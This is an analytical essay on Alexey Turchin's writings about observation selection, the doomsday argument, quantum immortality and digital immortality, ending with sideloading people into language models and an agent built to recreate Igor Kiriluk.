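In 2007 Turchin published an article of his own in Russian, in a volume on risk management from the Institute of Systems Analysis of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and he later posted an English version. *Why antropic principle stops to defend us* applies observation selection to natural disasters. Our record would contain no disaster that prevented intelligent life from developing whether such disasters were common or rare, so we can't simply project it into the future.

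For example, if 1,000 planets had complex life and a kind of disaster destroyed it on half of the remaining planets every 100 million years, about 31 would still have it after 500 million years. Scientists on those planets would find no such disaster in their own planet's past 500 million years and might conclude that they were safe, but about half of the planets would lose their complex life in the next 100 million. This reasoning requires only that the dead make no observations. It doesn't depend on being a random human or on counting people who have not been born, so it is much more secure than the doomsday argument.

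The bias is greatest for disasters that leave no survivors and smaller for those a species could live through. We can also look for records that do not depend on our survival, such as craters on the Moon. Turchin allows for this when he says that past frequencies are usable where we have additional information. The short paper by Tegmark and Bostrom that he translated uses the Earth's formation date in this way. If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such accidents happen less than once in a billion years.

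In the later draft, Turchin applied their estimate to natural disasters on Earth and found that, because of the bias, such disasters might be at most about ten times more likely than we think, which he called relatively safe. For instance, a fatal eruption thought to happen once in 100 million years might really happen once in ten million, but the risk would still be only about 1 in 100,000 per century.

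Turchin goes further in the 2007 article, arguing that our environment may be like an overinflated balloon, so that a small human disturbance could set off a catastrophe this century. He worries especially about global warming and deep drilling. One of his reasons is that some disasters may be overdue. This makes sense for a process that builds up energy, such as magma collecting under a supervolcano, where a long pause could leave the system easier to trigger. The reasoning doesn't apply to asteroid impacts, which do not become more likely as time passes without one.

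His other reason is that intelligent life is very rare, so some of the conditions for it may lie close to their limits. Rarity alone doesn't imply this, because a planet might need conditions that are both unusual and stable. Turchin gives a better argument in a passage on cosmology in the later draft, that when many conditions must all be right, most of the combinations that work have at least one condition near its limit. Suppose there are 20 independent conditions, each equally likely to fall anywhere in its permitted range. The chance that all 20 avoid the outermost tenth of their ranges is only about 12 per cent. But real conditions are not independent, and a condition near its limit in this sense may still be too far from it for people to push it past.

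Only measurements can show whether the Earth is close to a tipping point. For methane frozen under the Arctic, which Turchin names as a danger, we would need to know how much there is, how quickly warming could release it, and what happened to it in earlier warm periods. For drilling, we would need to know the pressure in a particular magma chamber and have a physical explanation of how a borehole could make it erupt. Observation selection can't predict the results of these studies, but it is a reason to do them and to distrust anyone who dismisses the danger merely because nothing has happened yet.

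### Betting on an unsettled argument

In his draft on the meta-doomsday argument, Turchin tries to work out what a reader should believe while the experts still disagree. He calls this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about something that reasoning could in principle settle. For example, before calculating a distant digit of pi, we can say there is a one-in-ten chance that it is a 9. The philosophical literature on the doomsday argument would take months to read, so Turchin proposes treating published authors as if they were betting their reputations.

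He counts eight authors for the argument and eleven against, which gives it a probability of 8/19, or 0.42. He then weights them by h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a scientist's papers. The supporters average 23.5 and the opponents 7.9, which raises the probability to 0.74. He splits this probability between two forms of the argument, giving about 0.49 to a strong form, in which extinction comes within a few centuries, and the rest to a mild form, in which it may be thousands or millions of years away.

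Turchin makes two arithmetic mistakes. He divides the opponents' total of 158 by 20, although there are only 11 opponents. The correct average is about 14.4, which lowers 0.74 to 0.62. He also assigns two of the eight supporters to the mild form but gives it a third of the probability instead of a quarter. With both mistakes corrected, the strong form comes out at about 0.47, so the errors nearly cancel.

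The method has more serious problems than the arithmetic. One of the eight supporters is Bostrom, whom Turchin himself describes as uncertain and who has written that the argument fails. Because the weighted version compares averages, adding a hundred opponents of average standing would not change the result. People who write about a strange argument are also not a fair sample of those who have considered it, since someone who finds it obviously wrong may not bother to publish. Even a perfect poll would give only the probability that the argument is valid, not the probability of extinction. If the argument is valid, it only shifts our initial estimate of that risk, and the ordinary dangers remain even if it is invalid. Turchin settles on roughly even odds that the argument is valid, which is a reasonable way to express uncertainty.

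In the same draft he proposes that the natural reference class is people who think about the doomsday argument. Animals can't belong to it, he says, and most humans have never considered the problem. If the class began in 1993 and he was writing in 2018, Gott's rule gives it an even chance of ending by 2043. He then checks whether interest was growing fast enough to bring the end nearer, but by his reading of the data, Google searches had fallen from about 16 a month in 2008 to 7 in 2017, while scholars kept publishing about 20 articles every six years. He recognizes that the class might end without a catastrophe, because people lose interest.

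His practical advice depends less on these numbers. If most civilisations die young, he advises focusing more on causes that could affect all of them and less on dangers peculiar to the Earth. He puts AI first on his list of such causes, although according to an appendix it is unlikely to be the universal one because some civilisations could ban it. He prefers work against these dangers to his more exotic proposals, such as choosing a survival strategy at random, because it would be useful even if the doomsday argument were wrong.

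### The 2025 test

In *Experimental testing*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, Turchin tested the premise that a person can learn something by treating himself as a random sample. He took facts about himself, doubled them as Gott's rule suggests, and compared the results with the true values.

| Quantity | Turchin's own value | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in a day | 15:14 on the clock | 30 | 24 |
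| Months in a year | Born in the 9th month | 18 | 12 |
| Distance from equator to pole | Born 6,190 km from the equator | 12,380 km | 10,000 km |
| Human life expectancy | Aged 50 | 100 years | 70–80 years |

All four estimates are within a factor of two. Turchin concluded that people can get useful information this way, but said it was still unclear whether this could prove the doomsday argument. A run of successes like this is not very surprising, because if a value is a random point in its range, doubling it gives an answer within a factor of two 75 per cent of the time.

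One reader repeated the test and got mixed results. The reader's birth in June gave a correct estimate of 12 months in a year, but seeing the post at one in the morning gave an estimate of two hours in a day. Turchin replied that the method finds only the order of magnitude, and that the two-hour estimate at least rules out a day lasting a millisecond or ten years.

Another reader asked for a control group and provided one using a random word generator. It produced "mosaic", which has six letters, and doubling six gives the number of months in a year. Nobody had sampled anything from the calendar, so the test could evidently succeed without random sampling. Turchin objected that the reader knew words usually have between one and ten letters. The reader replied that Turchin also knew how many months there are. Turchin had set no standard for failure in advance, and he had chosen quantities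 for which he expected the method to work. A birthday must fall within the year, whereas there is no known limit to how many humans might follow us.

Another objection would hold even if the experiment had been flawless. The number of months in a year does not affect how many observers exist, so self-sampling and self-indication give the same prediction for it. Their predictions about the future of humanity differ because the number of observers is what we are trying to find out. Turchin replied with the universal doomsday argument, and the reader pointed out that it also relies on self-sampling.

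## Digital immortality and survival through copies

Turchin also looked for ways individual people might avoid death. Batin and Turchin wrote *Futurology* to make readers act. The book presents a dilemma of immortality or catastrophe, and they hold everyone responsible for which future comes about.

It makes sense to treat global catastrophe and immortality together because the same technology could produce either. An AI that could work out how to stop ageing might also be able to kill everyone. Longer lives would also give people a personal stake in preventing rare disasters. If the risk of a fatal catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, a person has a 92 per cent chance of avoiding one over 80 years, but only a 37 per cent chance over 1,000 years.

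But the dilemma leaves out some possibilities. Research on ageing could fail while humanity avoids catastrophe, and people would go on dying at about the ages they do now. Both outcomes could also happen, for example if doctors stopped ageing in 2060 and a war killed everyone in 2080. The dilemma is therefore more useful as a call to action than as a forecast.

### The four plans

Turchin arranged the ways to avoid death as a series of backups, like his plans against catastrophe. Plan A is to stay alive, by fighting ageing and other causes of death, until a friendly AI can solve the problem for good. In a discussion of his chart *Immortality roadmap* (Turchin, 2015), he optimistically expected such an AI between 2050 and 2100. Turchin would be 77 in 2050 and 127 in 2100, five years older than the oldest person on record, so he told a reader that people need to beat ageing before the AI arrives.

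Plan B is cryonics, preserving the brain at a very low temperature until someone can revive it. Plan C is digital immortality, keeping enough data about a person for a future AI to reconstruct them. Plan D is to hope that immortality already exists in some form, perhaps because some version of each person always survives in a universe with many branches.

In a passage of the roadmap that appears in Boing Boing's *Scientist proposes new plan to resurrect the dead with a Dyson sphere* (2021), Turchin calls Plan D "just hope or a bet". He says Plan C is better than nothing but not particularly good either, because the data may be insufficient and nobody knows how to solve the problem of identity. He also expects every plan to end with human minds uploaded into a computer. If so, the problem of identity affects Plan A as well, because someone who stayed healthy until 2100 and then uploaded would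 have to ask whether the upload was still them.

### Reconstructing a person from data

Digital immortality begins with collecting data. *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) divides the main strategies into gathering data, running experiments and describing oneself. Turchin prioritizes facts that are predictive, valuable and unique. For example, knowing a person's native language helps predict much of what they will say, but knowing a phone number they have forgotten is no help.

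Somebody must then preserve the data until the technology exists, which may be harder than collecting it. When the company behind the chatbot app Replika turned to selling AI girlfriends, it disconnected its model of a dead man, Roman Mazurenko. Turchin responded by publishing his own data online, where anyone can copy it.

In the last step, a superintelligence would work backwards from a person's words and actions to the mind that produced them. Several minds might fit the same record, since two people can write the same letters while thinking different things. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) takes up the writer Paul Almond's suggestion to fill such gaps at random. If the record left ten yes-or-no facts open and every combination were equally likely, a guess would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. Turchin argues that wrong guesses would still be useful, because each would exactly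 match a person in some other universe, and a wrong guess made there might match you. This would work only if people in those universes made similar attempts. It would also be little comfort to relatives in this universe, who would nearly always get back someone slightly different from the person they had lost.

Even a perfect reconstruction raises the question of whether a copy is the same person. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds an exact copy on Mars. The main objection to calling this survival is that if the machine failed to destroy the original, there would be two people, and the one on Earth would have as much reason to fear death as before. The same objection seems to apply to a copy built after the original has died.

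Turchin replies that the alternatives have problems too. If identity requires an unbroken stream of consciousness, it is unclear why a patient survives deep anaesthesia, when brain activity almost stops. A stream could also divide smoothly into two, so continuity doesn't guarantee a single successor. He concludes that whether to use the machine depends on what one values. A mother should use it if she must reach Mars to save her children, but not for a holiday. The anaesthesia example is effective against theories based on consciousness alone, but less so against the view that a person survives only if their brain does, because the patient wakes up with the same brain. By advising against using the machine for a holiday, Turchin accepts that the traveller might really die.

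Turchin's fellow transhumanists in Russia also disagreed about what an immortal body or person would be, according to Bernstein's (2015) ethnography of the movement, *Freeze, die, come to life*. Some of the people she studied practised cryonics, while others planned robotic bodies for a future "consciousness transfer".

### Quantum immortality

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches where different things happen. Quantum immortality is the claim that an observer always continues in at least one branch. Turchin treats it as one form of "multiverse immortality", which could also be true in a single universe large enough to contain copies of everyone. In either case, every moment of experience must have a next one.

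The claim rests on two assumptions, one about physics and one about identity. The first is that whenever a person dies, a version of them who was the same up to that point survives somewhere. This requires the universe to be varied as well as vast, since identical copies would all die in the same way. The second is that this version's survival counts as the person's own. Someone who thinks only information matters can accept a copy in a distant galaxy, while someone who thinks identity requires a causal connection can accept only a branch that grew out of their own past.

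Turchin gives the theory a probability of 0.5 as an example and admits that such figures are arbitrary. He points out that two-thirds of the combinations in his table of theories allow some form of immortality, but counting theories is a poor way to find out which is true. A third of the table also covers the view that all conscious beings are really one, which he had already set aside as irrelevant. Without that third, the proportion is half.

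A common objection is that the surviving share of branches keeps shrinking. Imagine ten independent dangers, such as illnesses or accidents, each of which a person survives with a probability of 5/6:

(5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

The person is still alive in about 16 per cent of the branches after the tenth danger, and in the other 84 per cent their family has lost them. Turchin calls the share of branches in which a person survives their "measure". If what matters is the total amount of one's existence, losing most of it looks very much like dying.

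He replies that the share can grow again when people forget. Suppose two women have the same memories except that one first drank from a green cup and the other from a yellow one. If both forget the colour, they have the same mind, with twice the measure each had before. On this reasoning, forgetting three such facts would multiply the measure by eight, which would more than make up for the ten dangers above. People often lose memories as they approach death, so such merging might offset the loss of branches.

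This reply is weaker than the abstract of *Forever and Again* suggests. Turchin says that merging seems to work only for separate copies in a very large universe, and that it is unclear whether branches merge in the many-worlds case, which gives quantum immortality its name. He also notes that a person could gain a larger share of the universe by losing their memory, which he calls absurd. The mind that survives the merger is also simpler and keeps less of what made the original distinctive, so a person who wanted to live on as themselves may not consider it a gain.

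Turchin also replies that not everyone cares about measure. A person who cares only about their own experiences could ignore the branches they are absent from, but a parent who wants their child to be looked after could not. Turchin thinks evolution gave us mostly the parent's kind of values. V. Kosoy told him that quantum immortality should not change our choices at all if we calculate expected benefits correctly, which seems right for anyone with ordinary attachments to other people.

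A person who survives may also be badly injured. If an accident kills someone in 90 per cent of branches, badly injures them in 9 per cent and spares them in 1 per cent, they are badly injured in nine-tenths of the branches where they survive. The philosopher David Lewis drew the frightening conclusion that we should expect to live forever in an increasingly damaged state. István Aranyosi answered that severe brain damage removes the ability to suffer, so a person would more often find that they had avoided the accident altogether. Turchin considers this too comforting, since many painful or paralysing conditions leave the mind clear. He therefore insists that his theory is a strong argument against courting death.

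Turchin proposes cryonics as a way out. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of working and the chance of living to 2100 without it is one in a million, cryonics accounts for about 1,000 times as many of the surviving branches. Turchin says that its chance of success then rises to 50 per cent, the probability he gave the theory. But this figure leaves out the branches where the person is dead, and the revived person still exists in only 0.1 per cent of all branches. By similar reasoning, he says that a cancer patient who believed the theory should prefer risky surgery to long chemotherapy, but an arbitrary probability is a weak basis for that choice.

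The economist James Miller and Turchin have also asked whether people who expect to survive whatever happens should lower their estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. Suppose AI kills everyone in 89 per cent of branches, turns out well in 10 per cent, and keeps people alive to suffer in 1 per cent. Among the branches where anyone survives, AI has turned out well in about 91 per cent. But it still kills everyone in 89 per cent of all branches, and anyone deciding how to regulate AI should use that figure. Counting only the branches with survivors isn't wholly reassuring either, because it raises the chance of the worst outcome, being kept alive to suffer, from 1 to about 9 per cent. Turchin similarly warned in 2018 that multiverse immortality increases the subjective risk of falling into the hands of a cruel AI.

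### Sideloading

Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once they could take in a whole book at a time, Turchin could try something like Plan C without waiting for a superintelligence. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how to model a living person by giving a language model a very long prompt, the text it works from. The idea comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, whose hero expects to die and wants a model of himself to help his son. Sideloading requires no brain scan, but the person has to supply the data and correct the result.

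The prompt begins with about 30 general rules, which also work for other people. They tell the language model to act as an expert at simulating minds and specify where to look for facts and how to show the person's thoughts and actions alongside their words. They also place the person in a particular location on a normal day, because Turchin found that dramatic situations obscured the personality. A file of facts follows, with the most predictive first. He recommends at least 100 facts, preferably 500, along with a dated biography and descriptions of friends. Another file contains long-term memories, and a separate one contains chat logs from which the language model can pick up the person's style.

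Turchin tested his own sideload with questions about his kindergarten, school, university and friends. If it got a fact wrong, he added more facts. If it sounded wrong, he added examples or a rule such as "be less rude". When the answers lost their structure, he rewrote the general rules or switched to a different language model.

After about a month's work, Turchin estimated that the sideload was 70 per cent correct on facts and 20 per cent accurate on "vibe", or style and personality. He put its ability to produce brilliant new ideas at nearly zero. Nobody responded when he posted tweets it had written. He estimated that it contained about 1,000 of the perhaps 10,000 pages of memories he could write down.

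Turchin judged a model of himself, with help from only two friends, and he admits that a person can start to talk like their own sideload. Some of the model's mistakes came from stereotypes. It made him more vulgar than he is, probably because of his age and nationality, and wrongly described him as having thought about the dangers of AI since the 1990s. The LessWrong version of *Sideloading* mentions a better-controlled test by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who trained a language model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing. Experts could tell its answers from his more often than chance, but ordinary readers could not.

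Turchin does not say whether he used his LiveJournal in the memory file. He says the file, which is about 800,000 tokens long (a token is a few characters), consists mainly of his personal diaries from the previous 15 years. His other sources include chat logs, tweets and samples of his writing. Some LiveJournal entries may be among these texts, but the diaries could be separate from the public blog.

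Turchin and Sitelew call sideloading the only immortality technology that works as of 2024, but they also say that a sideload is not digital immortality, so it works only as an imitation. Turchin ranks only cloning lower for the chance that the result "will be me". He suggests setting the question of identity aside, because his continuity with his childhood is doubtful too and a sideload could still look after his projects. Looking after his projects is a good reason to make a sideload, but it isn't immortality, since a trusted friend could do the same.

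Turchin argues that we can't dismiss a sideload as just a program when it seems to suffer and then call it almost a copy of ourselves when all is well. One reader refused to be sideloaded for fear of what people might do to the copies. Turchin replied that if he published many happy copies, he would be less likely to find himself a suffering one. His reply assumes that observers are randomly sampled, which critics of the doomsday argument reject. The reader also doubted that most copies would be happy, because users treat such characters as playthings.

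### The recreation of Igor Kiriluk

Igor Kiriluk, one of the founders of the Russian Transhumanist Movement, died in 2022. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes how people who knew him built a model of him with his mother's permission, though he could not correct it himself. They had 2,000 pages of private communications, 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and his mother's memories, photographs and recordings, but no diaries, because Kiriluk never kept any. Claude Code, the Anthropic coding agent that built much of the system, also wrote an overview of it, which lists LiveJournal entries among Kiriluk's personal records but does not give their number. This is the clearest case of the movement's blogging becoming material for an attempt at digital immortality, though the entries came from Kiriluk's records, not Turchin's journal.

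The makers wanted an agent, a program that pursues its own goals as well as answering questions. Each reply takes about 25 steps. A Claude model plans it, Google's Gemini writes it, and Claude edits the draft. The makers used both models because Claude alone wrote too neatly to sound like Kiriluk and Gemini alone drifted out of character. The agent lives in a virtual garden, a tribute to his interest in paradise engineering, with a cat that his mother requested. It saves its conversations and starts itself every half hour to plan what to do next.

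The agent modeled on Kiriluk still forgets things, keeps bringing up his unfinished doctorate and needs manual corrections every day. An early version would accept that one of his articles had already been published, then later say he ought to finish it. The makers added a store of updated facts that overrides the old data. Kiriluk's closest friend, Sergey Kamenev, thought the agent captured his style, slang and interests very accurately. Other people reacted badly, mostly because of their Christianity or their views on consciousness.

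Kamenev's opinion is good evidence of a resemblance, but he knew what he was talking to and wanted the project to succeed. A stricter test would be to withhold some of Kiriluk's real messages from the agent, have it answer the same correspondents, and ask friends to tell its replies from his. If they couldn't, that would show that the agent could predict what he would write, but not whether it felt or remembered anything.

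The agent's statements can't settle this. In a post about its life, it wrote that it did not feel "not real" and described itching legs and changes in blood sugar. The program picks these symptoms at random, then blocks each one for a while to avoid repetition. One commenter compared the agent to a character written by Balzac, who could drink coffee and think about his next sentence while describing a man weeping over his dead lover. The commenter added that a language model probably learns an even easier way to produce the words, with little or no feeling behind them. One of the makers agreed that the agent's reports are not evidence of emotion, but suggested that people attribute their own feelings to it through empathy. This may explain why some friends say they "feel him".

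Kiriluk's brain is in cryonic storage, so Plans B and C are both under way for him. If doctors revived him, he and the agent might both call themselves Igor Kiriluk and tell the same stories about Moscow. The agent would imitate him as well as it had before his revival, but Kiriluk would not remember the garden or the cat.
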